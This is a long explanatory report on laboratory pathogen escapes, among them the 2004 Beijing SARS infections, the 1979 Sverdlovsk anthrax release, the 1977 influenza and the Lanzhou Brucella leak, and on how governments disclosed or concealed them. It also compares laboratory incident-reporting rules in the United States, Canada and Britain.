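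The nurse's doctors first treated her for an ordinary lung infection and then suspected tuberculosis. On 14 April they sent her to a larger hospital, which asked about contact with SARS patients and found no sign of any. Two relatives caring for her developed fevers on 16 and 17 April. On 19 April another chest X-ray made the doctors suspect SARS, and on 21 April a test found antibodies to the virus. The hospital told the district disease-control office that day, and the ministry told WHO on 22 April.

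On 23 April, within two days of the nurse's test, the ministry announced three more patients: Song; her mother, who had died four days earlier; and a 31-year-old researcher surnamed Yang at the institute. Radio Free Asia's *CHINA ANNOUNCES ONE DEATH FROM SARS, THREE OTHER CASES* (2004) reported that the ministry also said experts had tentatively traced the outbreak to infected laboratory workers. The authorities closed the institute, a leading state laboratory, the same day.

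The final count for the spring outbreak was nine cases: Song, the seven people in the chain of infection that began with her, and Yang. Yang had fallen ill on 17 April, and investigators found no close contact between him and Song. Walgate reported in *SARS escaped Beijing lab twice* that, according to WHO's spokesman in Beijing, the two had apparently caught the virus in separate incidents. WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2004) noted on 28 April that patients had passed through open wards at seven hospitals before anyone suspected SARS. The authorities eventually quarantined 862 people who might have been exposed. WHO commended the authorities for acting swiftly once they recognised the outbreak.

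The cause took longer to find. A joint team from WHO and China had visited the institute twice by 4 May, but neither Song nor Yang was known to have worked with live virus that spring. On 18 May WHO said it still had not traced the infections to a single source or error, and that the exact cause might never be known. The US State Department reproduced that statement in *China's Latest SARS Outbreak Has Ended, U.N. Health Agency Says* (2004).

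The investigators eventually attributed the outbreak to virus that the institute's staff believed they had killed. Researchers had treated SARS virus with two detergents for 30 minutes in the BSL-3 laboratory, then used it in an ordinary room in the department that studied diarrhoea viruses. Nobody had tested whether the method worked or checked the batches. Virus fragments from the body of Song's mother closely matched a strain that the staff used in that room. This is strong evidence that the outbreak came from the institute, but weaker evidence that the detergent-treated virus caused it. The main evidence for that is that the experiments took place when the infected staff would have caught the virus.

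Lim, Ng and Tsang blame all three accidents on poor laboratory practice, not on a physical failure of containment. The Beijing evidence fits that. Staff carried live virus out of the BSL-3 laboratory believing it was dead, and better airflow or stronger seals would not have prevented this.

### The two February infections, and who knew what

The antibody tests in May showed that two researchers, whom Liang and colleagues call R and C, had been infected earlier. Both had been experimenting with SARS virus and had fallen ill in early February, about seven weeks before Song. Including them, the institute's accidents infected 11 people.

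The Chinese magazine *Caijing* made the two February cases public on 21 May. Demaneuf says that the health ministry mentioned them only in early July, and did not say then that the illnesses dated from February. Liang and colleagues cite another WHO document that, unlike the joint report, counted at least four people who might have caught SARS at the institute.

| | Singapore | Taipei | Beijing, spring | Beijing, February |
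|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happened | 23 August 2003 | 5 December 2003 | March 2004 (Song), April (Yang) | Late January or early February 2004 |
| Detected | 8 September | 17 December | 21 April | May |
| Traced | 23 September | 17 December, provisionally | 23 April, provisionally | May |
| Notified | By 9 September | 17 December | 21 April (district), 22 April (WHO) | May, through the ministry's inquiry |
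| Made public: the case | 9 September | 17 December | 22–23 April | 21 May, by *Caijing* |
| Made public: the findings | 23 September, in full | January 2004 | 1 July, in summary | July, in brief |

The virus went undetected for 16 days in Singapore, 12 days in Taipei, at least 30 days in the spring outbreak in Beijing, and about three months in the February cases.

The institute had the earliest chance to notice the infections. According to Demaneuf's summary of the ministry's findings, two laboratory staff developed fevers and one spent two weeks in hospital, but the institute paid no attention and reported nothing. It was already subject to ministry rules on monitoring its staff's health and reporting accidents. *Caijing* reported that the institute did not suspect SARS in Song either, and did not look further into her illness after she left for Anhui.

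In *Officials punished for SARS virus leak*, published in the state newspaper *China Daily*, Zhang (2004) wrote that officials had not noticed Song's symptoms and that the Chinese CDC had failed to report its researchers' abnormal health at once. Officials could not have reported symptoms they had not noticed, so the second criticism probably refers mainly to other staff.

The ministry apparently learned of the outbreak on 21 or 22 April, and WHO on the 22nd, but the ministry may have known about the laboratory's weaknesses earlier. In July 2004 *Xinmin Weekly*, another Chinese magazine, reported that ministry officials had inspected the BSL-3 laboratory in February, found problems and asked for a plan to correct them, but that the Chinese CDC had not seriously carried it out. Demaneuf wonders whether the illnesses of R and C prompted the visit, but a simpler explanation is that the ministry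 had been inspecting laboratories across the country since the Taipei case. The inspectors let the laboratory stay open, much as WHO's inspectors had in Birmingham.

### What China published, and whom it punished

The health ministry announced its conclusions on 1 July 2004. It called the outbreak a major incident due to negligence, according to Radio Free Asia's *TOP CHINESE DISEASE EXPERT QUITS OVER SARS OUTBREAK* (2004). The ministry listed six faults, including untested methods, untrained students doing high-risk work and the failure to report fevers. Only extracts of the underlying report became public. Della-Porta, who had not taken part in the Beijing investigation, said he had hoped for "a full, more open account of what happened".

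Chinese journalists supplied some of the missing details. Insiders told the newspaper *Southern Weekend* that the department had moved its refrigerator of SARS virus into a corridor because the room was overcrowded. Demaneuf relies on these journalists' articles for much of the Beijing story. The articles depend on unnamed staff, who may have held grudges, but their account of the refrigerator is consistent with WHO's complaint in May about how and where the institute stored its samples.

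Five officials lost their posts. Li Liming, the director of the Chinese CDC, resigned along with his deputy, and the ministry removed the institute's director, its deputy director and the head of the diarrhoea-virus department. All five also received other disciplinary punishments, although Demaneuf found that several later held senior positions again. Li had apologised in May, saying that this infection had spread to other people, unlike the earlier ones in Singapore and Taiwan. The punishments were for both unsafe work and failing to report, so they don't show how much weight the government gave to each.

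The government then published laboratory guidelines in May, and in November the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a regulation on biosafety in laboratories that handle disease-causing microbes. Several provisions closely fit Song's case. If a worker develops symptoms that could come from a dangerous pathogen handled in the laboratory, the head of the laboratory must report this to the institution's infection-control staff and send someone with the worker to hospital. The worker must tell the doctors which pathogens they have recently been in contact with. These duties would have helped with R and C, who knew they worked with SARS virus. Song might still have told her doctors only about the virus she was studying, because she did not know she had been near another.

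### Why were the outcomes so different?

Memories of the 2003 epidemic probably explain why the authorities reported so quickly once they had a diagnosis. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that China's lack of cooperation had initially delayed WHO's response in 2003. The next year, China's health ministry told WHO within a day of the nurse's test. But all three places had been through the epidemic, so memory can't explain why Beijing detected its cases so much more slowly. The city had recorded 2,521 probable cases in 2003, yet its doctors mistook the nurse's illness for tuberculosis.

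In Taipei, the memory of SARS may even have delayed reporting. If his father was right, Chan stayed at home partly because he dreaded what a new SARS case would do to Taiwan. His silence accounts for up to six days of the delay there, but the patients in the other two cases sought medical help repeatedly. Song later told reporters that she had never been in a laboratory that stored SARS virus, so she had nothing to disclose.

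The failure to recognise symptoms explains far more of the difference. The Singapore hospital learned where its patient had worked and tested him for SARS within five days of admitting him. In Beijing, the official definition of a suspected case made such a test less likely. According to Liang and colleagues, it required recent contact with a SARS patient or travel to an area with SARS. In March 2004 no such area existed, and Song had met no patient. The first person infected in a laboratory outbreak could therefore not meet the definition, however typical the symptoms. China had also ended its nationwide system of daily SARS reports on 1 April, three days after Song entered hospital.

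The institute could have made up for this. Song's doctors may not have known which viruses were in the building, but the institute's managers did, and a simple record of staff fevers would have shown a pattern by April. Lim, Ng and Tsang describe a similar electronic system that Hong Kong hospitals set up after the epidemic to alert managers to unusual sickness among staff.

Outside investigators had little effect on how quickly the infections were reported, because they arrived after the diagnosis. They may have affected how much became public, but their presence did not ensure full publication. WHO experts took part in all three inquiries. In Singapore, one of them chaired the panel, and the ministry published the whole report. In Beijing, they supported a panel of seven Chinese experts, some of whom came from the Chinese CDC, the institute's parent body, and the ministry decided what to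 release. The Beijing case was also harder to investigate, with several infections and no obvious exposure. That may well explain much of the ten weeks before the ministry announced a cause, but it does not explain why the ministry published only a summary.

For the April outbreak, the evidence is mostly against state secrecy as an explanation. The ministry publicly linked the outbreak to a prestigious state institute almost at once, and Taiwan was as quick to link its own case to a military institute. Secrecy is a more plausible explanation for the unpublished report and for the ministry's late and incomplete acknowledgement of R and C.

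Published evidence does not establish whether anyone at the institute concealed those two infections in February. The staff had a motive to do so, because in December 2003 a ministry official had told state television that a laboratory accident that infected anyone would be a crime against the people. The managers had reason to check for SARS, because two of their SARS researchers had fallen ill with SARS-like symptoms less than two months after the Taipei case. An antibody test could have shown whether the two had been infected before Song arrived on 7 March.

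## What happened when governments hid or denied an escape?

In 1979, anthrax from a Soviet military plant killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The government blamed contaminated meat, and a Russian leader first publicly contradicted that explanation thirteen years later. Other governments have concealed less, for instance by announcing an accident but withholding the number of people infected. By contrast, China's health ministry quickly linked the 2004 Beijing SARS outbreak to a state laboratory.

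### Sverdlovsk and the tainted meat

Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, an industrial city in the Urals, had 1.2 million inhabitants at the time. Compound 19, a military microbiology facility, stood in the south of the city. Dhawan and colleagues relay an account that workers there removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it, and that the machines then ran as usual for several hours.

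Anthrax is mainly a disease of grazing animals. People usually catch it through the skin from an infected animal, and more rarely by eating its meat or breathing in spores, the bacterium's hardy dormant form. Contaminated meat does not easily explain a cluster of deaths from inhaled spores, so the main dispute became how the victims had caught the disease.

*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, *Science*, 1994) is the best account of the outbreak. The earliest illness with an established date began on 4 April. Laboratory tests identified anthrax on 11 April. By then at least 21 people had died, going by the dates in the team's list of patients, and at least 41 more died afterwards.

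Newspapers and posters warned residents about uninspected meat and sick animals, and officials burned meat at checkpoints on the roads from the south. Clinics offered vaccination to 59,000 people, and about 80% accepted. Fire crews washed buildings and trees in the district where most patients lived. This makes little sense as a precaution against bad meat, and it suggests that somebody in charge suspected the disease had spread through the air.

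The plant's senior officers did not tell the doctors about the accident. Medical teams gave preventive antibiotics to patients' households. If they had known that spores had drifted across the southern district, they could have given antibiotics to everyone who lived or worked there. Nobody can say how many people this would have saved, but victims most commonly fell ill nine or ten days after breathing in the spores, so there was some time to act.

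Local medical officials later told Meselson's team that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital and public health records. Dhawan and colleagues add that officials falsified the records of early cases and gave families false reports of how their relatives had died.

The secret lasted about seven months, until a Russian-language magazine reported in November 1979 that there had been an explosion at a military facility in Sverdlovsk and a cloud of deadly bacteria. The Western press took up the story early in 1980. American agencies believed that victims had inhaled spores from the facility. The charge was serious because the Soviet Union had joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing such weapons. Later in 1980, Soviet journals responded with articles about an outbreak among livestock south of the city. Guillemin's *Anthrax*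 recounts the official version, in which 64 people died after eating tainted meat from the black market.

### How the story held up abroad

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, spent years asking to send independent scientists to Sverdlovsk. In 1986, according to his memo *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (Meselson, 1986), he tried again through the head of the Pugwash Conferences, an international network of scientists concerned with arms control. Soviet officials invited him to Moscow, but not to Sverdlovsk, to meet four doctors who had dealt with the epidemic.

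Two of the Soviet physicians came to the United States in 1988 and presented their account in detail. They counted 96 patients, 79 with intestinal anthrax and 17 with the skin form, and said that all 64 deaths were among the intestinal cases. Meselson and three colleagues who attended found the account plausible, but wanted more evidence from autopsies and more evidence about how the disease had spread.

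Their reaction is understandable, because anthrax had been present in the region's animals since before 1917, and sheep and cattle south of the city had died of it that April. The Soviet government could therefore support a false explanation with true facts. The visitors could question the doctors but could not check what the doctors had left out.

The official story began to lose credibility in 1990, when Russian newspapers and magazines interviewed Sverdlovsk physicians who doubted it. Officials at the plant told reporters that they had been developing a better vaccine in 1979 and knew of no escape. Late in 1991 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, ordered an adviser to find the cause. Yeltsin had been the region's Communist Party chief during the epidemic. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted him as saying "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause".

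Russia's admission was one quoted sentence, and Yeltsin gave no details. Within four months, in September, a Russian newspaper reported that the chairman of the committee he had created to oversee biological and chemical disarmament doubted that the infection had come from the plant.

Better evidence came from the pathologists who had carried out the autopsies in 1979. They had kept notes and tissue samples, and in 1993 they published findings that the victims had inhaled the spores. The findings disproved the claim that the dead had caught anthrax from their food, but did not show where the spores had come from. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) summarised this work for specialists in chemical and biological defence.

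### How Meselson's team found the source

The team went to Sverdlovsk in June 1992 and again in August 1993. Without the hospital files, it first had to work out who had died. Its main source was a list of 68 names that officials had compiled from KGB records to compensate the families. Names on the list also appeared on 61 gravestones in the part of the cemetery reserved for anthrax victims and in 41 of the pathologists' 42 autopsies, which let the team check it. After removing three people whose tissue did not support the diagnosis and adding one unidentified man, the team counted 66 deaths. It also identified 11 survivors.

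To find out where these people had been, Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist, directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and with nine survivors or their relatives. The team established both the home and the workplace of 66 patients, including some survivors, and mapped where each had probably spent the daytime in the first week of April. It placed most day workers at their workplaces, and pensioners, night workers and people on holiday at their homes.

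Of the 66, 57 fell within a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more worked elsewhere but lived in the strip. Of the remaining six, three had jobs that could have taken them into it, such as driving a truck. If contaminated meat had been the source, the cases would probably not have clustered by workplace.

Five of the patients helped narrow down the date of exposure. They lived and normally worked in other parts of the city, but that week they had attended classes for military reservists at Compound 32, an army base next to Compound 19. The classes began at 8:30 a.m. on Monday 2 April, as one man's diary notes confirmed, and the reservists went home every evening. If they breathed in the spores at the base, they did so on or after that Monday. The first known patient in the city was ill by Wednesday.

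Documents from vets and local officials recorded anthrax that April in six rural villages, all on a continuation of the same strip. In Abramovo, 50 km from the plant, seven sheep and a cow died or had to be slaughtered between 5 and 10 April. A line through the human and animal cases ran from the north-north-west, on a compass bearing of 330 degrees, plus or minus 10.

Meselson's team then obtained weather readings for the city's airport from an archive in Colorado. Between the reservists' arrival and the first known illness, the wind blew along this line only on 2 April, from four in the morning until seven in the evening. During the rest of the month, fewer than 2% of readings showed wind from that direction. The team concluded that the spores had escaped from Compound 19 during the day on 2 April 1979. Dhawan and colleagues give the date as 3 or 4 April, which is hard to reconcile with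 the wind readings.

The team also calculated whether a cloud from the plant could have caused this pattern. A person inhales a number of spores equal to the concentration of spores in the air, multiplied by how long the cloud lasts and by the person's breathing rate (about 0.03 cubic metres a minute during light work). At a ceramics factory 2.8 km downwind, about 2% of the workers in the pipe shop died. On the team's lower estimate, based on experiments with monkeys and a US military estimate for humans, nine inhaled spores would kill 2% of people. To deliver nine spores at that distance, the plant would have had to release about 4 billion, which weigh a few milligrams. Other assumptions gave a figure 150 times as large, or nearly a gram.

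Yeltsin's disarmament official had objected that an escape from Compound 19 should have caused far more cases close to the plant. The team answered that a cloud widens as it travels, spreading over more ground. Between 0.3 and 3 km downwind, the calculated dosage along the middle of the cloud fell by a factor of 40, but the total across its width fell by a factor of only 4.

An escape does not neatly explain every fact. The team could not explain why none of the recorded patients was younger than 24. Soviet documents also mention that one sheep was slaughtered on 28 March and another died on 3 April, and the first would be too early for the cloud to have infected it. But the team found no record that anyone had diagnosed anthrax in either animal, and a natural outbreak would not explain why people and livestock fell ill along a single line that matched the wind direction on one day.

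### The influenza of 1977

The H1N1 influenza virus that spread around the world in 1977 almost certainly came from a freezer, but no one has established whose. H1N1 had stopped circulating in people twenty years earlier. Chinese scientists isolated the virus in north-eastern China in May 1977, but the Soviet Union was the first to report it to WHO. *The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences* dates that report to December, a month after the first known Soviet case. Dhawan and colleagues date it to September, which would be before that case, and say that China reported the virus in May 1978, a year after its scientists had found it.

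The disease was mild and mostly affected people aged 26 or younger, because older people had immunity from the years when similar viruses were common. *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate* (Rozo and Gronvall, 2015) compared a surface protein of the 1977 virus with samples from the 1940s and 1950s, and found it was 98.4% identical to strains collected between 1948 and 1951 in the United States and Italy. Influenza viruses mutate constantly as they spread, so a virus that had been infecting people or animals for 27 years would have changed much more.

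At the time, WHO ruled out a laboratory accident after consulting influenza researchers in both countries, who said their laboratories had never kept H1N1 virus or had not worked with it for a long time. WHO had no independent way to check this. Dhawan and colleagues write that Western scientists also avoided the subject because they wanted to keep cooperating with Soviet and Chinese colleagues during the Cold War.

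Rozo and Gronvall think the 1977 H1N1 virus more probably came from a failed vaccine trial than from a laboratory accident. They consider its release as a weapon unlikely but can't exclude it. An outbreak of swine influenza at an American army base in 1976 had revived interest in H1N1 vaccines, and a factory in Odessa was mass-producing a live one in 1977. Many of the 1977 samples grew poorly at higher temperatures, which is typical of viruses weakened for vaccines. C. M. Chu, a prominent Chinese virologist, told an American colleague that the virus came from trials in which researchers had exposed several thousand military recruits to live H1N1.

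Chu's statement is the most specific evidence for a trial, but it is a private remark that others reported later. Rozo and Gronvall also argue that a single accident would not have produced nearly identical viruses in three parts of north-east China at almost the same time. This argument is weaker. Genetic differences suggest that the virus had been circulating for about a year before anyone detected it, so it could have spread to all three places from one laboratory.

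Which explanation is correct matters for the debate Rozo and Gronvall were part of, about the safety of experiments that make viruses more dangerous. It matters less for disclosure because, in either case, some institution had an old virus in storage, and no state has acknowledged responsibility after nearly fifty years.

### Ebola at Vektor

Vektor is a Russian virology centre near Novosibirsk that produced biological weapons in Soviet times. On 5 May 2004 one of its researchers, Antonina Presnyakova, pricked herself with a syringe while working with guinea pigs infected with Ebola virus. She died on 19 May. CIDRAP's *Russian scientist dies of Ebola after lab accident* (2004) noted that a report by the news agency Itar-Tass appeared on ProMED, a website for outbreak alerts, on 22 May, so the public learned of the accident within 17 days.

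It is less clear when WHO learned of the accident. The Irish Times' *Russian scientist dies of Ebola infection* cites a press report that Vektor had been slow to notify WHO and had done so only the previous week. A spokeswoman for the centre denied this. If the press report was right, WHO learned of the accident about two weeks after it happened, around the time Presnyakova died. As with SARS, no treaty yet obliged Russia to report the case. The centre treated her in a hospital on its own grounds and kept her contacts under observation for three weeks, so any delay probably put few people at risk.

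An earlier death, in 1996, was that of Makovetskaya, a researcher who worked on Ebola at a Russian military laboratory. A general in charge of biological defence told Russian journalists that she had cut herself through her gloves and hidden the accident from her superiors until it was too late, according to Bangor Daily News' *Ebola crisis rekindles concerns about secret research in Russian military labs* (2014). He may well have been right, but his organisation also had an interest in blaming her.

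### Lanzhou: the source disclosed, the numbers withheld

In Lanzhou, in north-west China, officials quickly named the source of a *Brucella* outbreak but took much longer to admit how large the outbreak was. The bacteria came from a state-owned vaccine factory that had been using expired disinfectant.

The infections were first discovered at a veterinary research institute less than 500 metres away. Two students there tested positive on 28 November, according to *A systematic analysis of and recommendations for public health events involving brucellosis*. Staff suspected the institute's own laboratory mice, and the institute closed to search for the source. But researchers there told the Chinese news magazine Caixin that people who had never touched animals were also testing positive, according to its investigation *A Year On, a Quieter Outbreak Still Sickens Thousands in Northwest China*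 (2020).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 July – 20 August 2019 | Happened: the factory releases *Brucella* |
| 28 November 2019 | Detected: two students test positive |
| By 26 December 2019 | Traced: investigators identify the factory |
| Between 28 November and 26 December 2019 | Notified: health authorities learn of the infections, on a date that is unclear |
| 26 December 2019 | Made public: the outbreak and its source |
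| 15 September 2020 | Made public: the first total that included residents |

The first positive tests came 100 days after the release ended. Officials then took 28 days to trace the source and announce it, a reasonable time for a disease that doctors often mistake for influenza or rheumatism. At a briefing on 26 December, they said 181 of 671 people tested at the institute had antibodies to *Brucella*, and only one had symptoms.

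More than 10,000 people lived within a kilometre of the factory. The city offered them free blood tests. By the end of February 2020 it had tested about 20,000 people, and more than 3,000 had tested positive. It did not publish these results. Officials said that the leak had contained too few bacteria to damage anyone's health, and that people without symptoms needed no treatment.

Caixin interviewed 40 residents who had tested positive. Nearly half still had symptoms a year after the leak, but only two had a formal diagnosis of brucellosis. One of them, a shopkeeper, fell ill in September 2019 but was not diagnosed until March 2020. A doctor told her that by then she had missed the best time for treatment. The covid-19 epidemic was overwhelming hospitals in those months, which explains some of the delay in treating people but not why the city withheld a number it already had.

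Caixin published its investigation on 14 September 2020. The next day, the city's health commission announced that 3,245 of almost 22,000 people had tested positive, according to the National Health Commission's *Lanzhou provides compensation, treatment to brucella patients* (2020). The timing strongly suggests that the article forced the announcement, although the city was already retesting residents and may have been preparing one. The city and provincial health commissions refused when Global Times, a state newspaper, asked for more information that week, according to its article *Brucellosis infections in NW China worse than earlier revealed*.

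The total rose to 6,620 in early November, according to China Daily's *6,620 brucella cases confirmed in NW China, compensation allocated* (2020), and reached 10,528 by the end of that month, out of 68,571 people tested. The share of positive tests stayed between about 12% and 15%, so the increase came mainly from more testing and does not show that the disease was still spreading. Not all 10,528 people were ill, since an antibody test shows only that someone has been infected.

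### Pirbright: an escape that was hard to deny

The 2007 foot-and-mouth escape at Pirbright could also have embarrassed a government. The leaking pipe carried waste from a vaccine factory owned by a private company, Merial, to a treatment plant on the government-funded research institute's side of the site. Britain still reported the outbreak at once and published the findings of its inquiries into the escape within weeks.

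The escape was almost impossible to deny. The virus was a 1967 strain that no longer circulated anywhere in the world, and laboratories at Pirbright, within a few miles of the sick cattle, kept it. Pirbright was also the only place in Britain with permission to keep foot-and-mouth virus. In Sverdlovsk, by contrast, the authorities could point to a natural source of anthrax. The 1977 influenza was also plainly unnatural, but nothing connected it to a particular laboratory.

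The rules for animal diseases also encouraged governments to report quickly. Governments must notify the World Organisation for Animal Health within 24 hours of confirming an outbreak, and Dhawan and colleagues point out that delay risks an immediate ban on the country's exports.

Prompt publication did not settle who was to blame. Merial and the institute blamed each other, although Merial grew the virus in batches of thousands of litres and the institute used tiny amounts. People at the site had long known that the drains were damaged, but nobody had repaired them. As at Birmingham, outsiders learned of a known weakness only after the pathogen had escaped. The outbreak reached eight premises, led to the slaughter of 1,578 animals and cost about £200 million.

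### The records missing from the SARS-CoV-2 inquiry

The origin of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes covid-19, remains in dispute. WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), by an advisory group of outside scientists, describes the records that the group and WHO requested but did not receive.

WHO asked China for staff health records, biosafety documents and audits from laboratories in Wuhan, where doctors found the first known cases of COVID-19. The laboratories included the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the local disease-control centre. China refused requests for audits and staff interviews, and proposed that investigators look at laboratories in other countries. In announcing the report, WHO (2025) added that China had not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients or more detailed information about animals sold at Wuhan's markets.

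WHO also asked the United States and Germany for the data behind their governments' reports on the virus. The United States did not grant access. Germany replied that it was still preparing its report and would respond when it had finished.

The missing records concern both the markets and the laboratories, and a refusal to share them doesn't show what they contain. The group said the origin would remain inconclusive until it received them or other data emerged. In *COVID's origins* (2026), published in *Nature* that February, 23 of its original members discussed the outstanding requests again.

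### What ended the concealment?

| Escape | Official position | How long it lasted | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, 1977 | Laboratories had not been working with the virus | Still no admission after nearly 50 years | Genetic match with strains from about 1950 |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | People ate contaminated meat | 13 years, until Yeltsin's statement | Autopsies, victims' whereabouts, animal deaths and wind records |
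| Vektor, 2004 | The centre denied telling WHO late | Public after 17 days; date of notice to WHO disputed | A press report, which the centre rejected |
| Lanzhou, 2019 | The leak was harmless; no total for residents | Almost nine months after the source was public | Residents' test results and interviews |

The authorities did not control most of the evidence against their official accounts. The KGB could take files from Sverdlovsk's hospitals, but the gravestones, the families' memories and weather readings in Colorado remained. Rozo and Gronvall could test the laboratories' denials against old virus samples from other countries. In Lanzhou, thousands of people knew their own test results, so a journalist could check the official account by asking enough of them.

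Such evidence did not bring out the truth on its own. American agencies were right about Sverdlovsk in 1980, but the Soviet government never changed its story. Meselson's team could interview the families only after the Soviet Union collapsed and a Russian university invited them. The genetic evidence about the 1977 influenza has been available since 1978, but no government has admitted an escape, perhaps because the evidence doesn't point to any one country.

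Outside investigations have limits even when they succeed. By 1994 Meselson's team knew which compound the spores had come from and the day they escaped, but not what the staff had been doing there or why the spores got out. Only people who had worked inside the plant could explain that.

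## What must laboratories report, and how much goes unreported?

Reporting laws require laboratories to tell an authority what went wrong, so that nobody has to reconstruct it years later. The United States, Canada and Britain all have such laws, and China and Singapore wrote new biosafety rules after the SARS infections. Where the law covers exposures as well as infections, nearly all reports are of exposures. In Canada, about 3% of the exposure incidents that laboratories confirmed from 2016 to 2024 led to a confirmed infection. Nobody knows how many accidents go unreported, but journals and other public sources clearly include only a small part of those that happen.

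### The rules in three countries

Select agents are pathogens and toxins that the US government considers a severe threat to human, animal or plant health, such as anthrax, Ebola virus and ricin. Any laboratory that wants to work with one must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which CDC and the US Department of Agriculture run together. According to the program's annual report for 2024, a laboratory must notify the program immediately of every theft, loss or release, and then has seven days to submit a written form. "Release" covers any exposure of a worker, even if the pathogen never left the room, and any leak past the primary barriers, such as a safety cabinet. Unregistered laboratories must also report, such as a hospital laboratory that discovers anthrax in a patient's blood sample.

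The public sees totals but not individual cases. The laws behind the programme require the government to tell Congress each year how many notifications it received and what they concerned, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Report to Congress* (2021). That report became public because Judicial Watch, a conservative legal group, requested it under freedom of information law. The individual notifications are exempt from such requests. According to CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports*, the programme has also published its own annual report since June 2016. By then, the reporting duty had already existed for 13 years.

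A second set of American rules comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. Its guidelines cover work with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, meaning DNA or RNA that scientists have engineered or made artificially. They are a condition of funding, so they don't bind companies that take no NIH money. NIH (2026) compares its current rules with proposed ones. Under the current rules, institutions must immediately report any overt exposure at BSL-2 and any overt or potential exposure at BSL-3 or BSL-4. They have 30 days to report other significant accidents, illnesses, problems and violations. Anyone can request these reports under freedom of information law.

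Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act is broader. It applies to all licensed facilities, whoever pays for the work, and to all pathogens except those in the lowest of Canada's four risk groups. Laboratories must report an exposure to the Public Health Agency of Canada "without delay" and later send a second report on its causes. They must also report some incidents in which nobody was exposed, such as when a pathogen goes missing or they find one their licence doesn't cover.

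The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Voluntary Incident Reporting* lists three gaps in the Act's coverage: incidents involving the mildest pathogens, infections from uncultured samples such as blood, and incidents at facilities that need no licence. Laboratories have voluntarily reported 213 incidents of these kinds. The agency publishes an analysis of the mandatory reports every year, and the incident data have been available to download from Canada's Open Government Portal since June 2025.

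Britain has no single law for laboratory accidents, but the Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations 2013 (RIDDOR) cover workplaces generally. Employers must report any incident that released, or could have released, a biological agent likely to cause severe human illness. They must notify HSE, the workplace safety regulator, by the quickest practicable means and send a written report within ten days. They must also report any illness that a doctor attributes to a biological agent at work. HSE publishes statistics on these reports, but not usually the reports themselves.

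| Rule | What triggers a report | Who must hear, and how fast | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| US select agent regulations | Theft, loss or release of a listed pathogen or toxin, including any exposure | Federal Select Agent Program: immediately, then a form within seven days | Yearly totals |
| NIH guidelines | Exposures and other significant accidents in work with engineered DNA or RNA | NIH: immediately or within 30 days, depending on the accident | Reports, on request |
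| Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act | Exposures and infections from all but the mildest pathogens; some incidents without exposure | Public Health Agency of Canada: without delay, then a follow-up report | Yearly analysis and a dataset |
| Britain's RIDDOR | An actual or possible escape of a dangerous agent; illness caught at work | HSE: by the quickest practicable means, then a report within ten days | Statistics |

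Suppose a technician pricks a finger with a needle carrying ordinary *Salmonella*, washes the wound and stays well. A licensed laboratory in Canada must report this. An American laboratory need not report it under either federal rule, because *Salmonella* is not a select agent and nobody has genetically modified this strain. If a colleague had inserted a gene into the bacterium, a university with NIH funding would have to notify NIH of the accident immediately. A British laboratory must report the accident only if the strain is likely to cause severe illness. If the needle had carried anthrax, the laboratory would have to report the accident in all three countries.

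These boundaries affect what the statistics include. The Federal Select Agent Program states that no laboratory worker has died from work with select agents in a regulated laboratory since it began in 2003. But in 2009 Malcolm Casadaban, a geneticist at the University of Chicago, died of plague after a weakened strain of the bacterium infected him in his laboratory. The government had exempted that strain from the rules because it seemed harmless to healthy adults, so the programme's statement is accurate but excludes his death.

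### The 2025 executive order

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It mainly concerns gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen in ways that may make it more infectious or harmful. The order suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous research of this kind until officials had written a new policy. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists the notices NIH sent researchers in May and June 2025, the second of which dealt with terminating or suspending such projects.

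The new policy appeared on 20 July 2026, about ten months after the order's deadline. ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, says in its notice *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that it replaces a 2024 policy on research that people could misuse or that might produce a pandemic pathogen. The policy itself, also titled *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Borderline projects may go ahead only after an independent body has reviewed them.

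It also requires scientists who find that a federally funded project may meet the definition of dangerous research to stop at once and notify their institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. This duty depends on what the research might produce, so an ordinary spill or needle injury doesn't count. The definition covers research that has a "substantial risk" of, for example, helping a pathogen infect new species, and that could have significant consequences for society. Two careful researchers could easily disagree about whether an unexpected result meets it, so scientists must judge for themselves when the 24 hours begin.

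Much less of this will be public. Institutions must tell their main federal funder once a year about any dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research that others pay for, but the government will treat this as confidential business information where appropriate. The independent review body will publish an annual account of its recommendations, without sensitive details.

Little had changed in practice by late 2026. The policy keeps the 2025 suspension in force until agencies have issued their own guidance, due by mid-January 2027, and set up the reviews. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that implementation was due in mid-November, which matches a separate deadline for listing foreign institutions that federal money may not support. The policy largely does not restrict privately funded research.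 It notes that stopping all such work would require further legislation, and a working group is to consider other steps the government could take.

NIH's own plans would do more to change how American laboratories report accidents. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published on 19 August, proposed replacing the guidelines on engineered DNA and RNA with a policy that would cover most laboratory research with biological hazards, including unmodified pathogens that cause human disease. In the *Salmonella* example, an NIH-funded university would have to record the needle injury whether or not anyone had modified the bacterium. NIH took comments on the proposal until 19 October.

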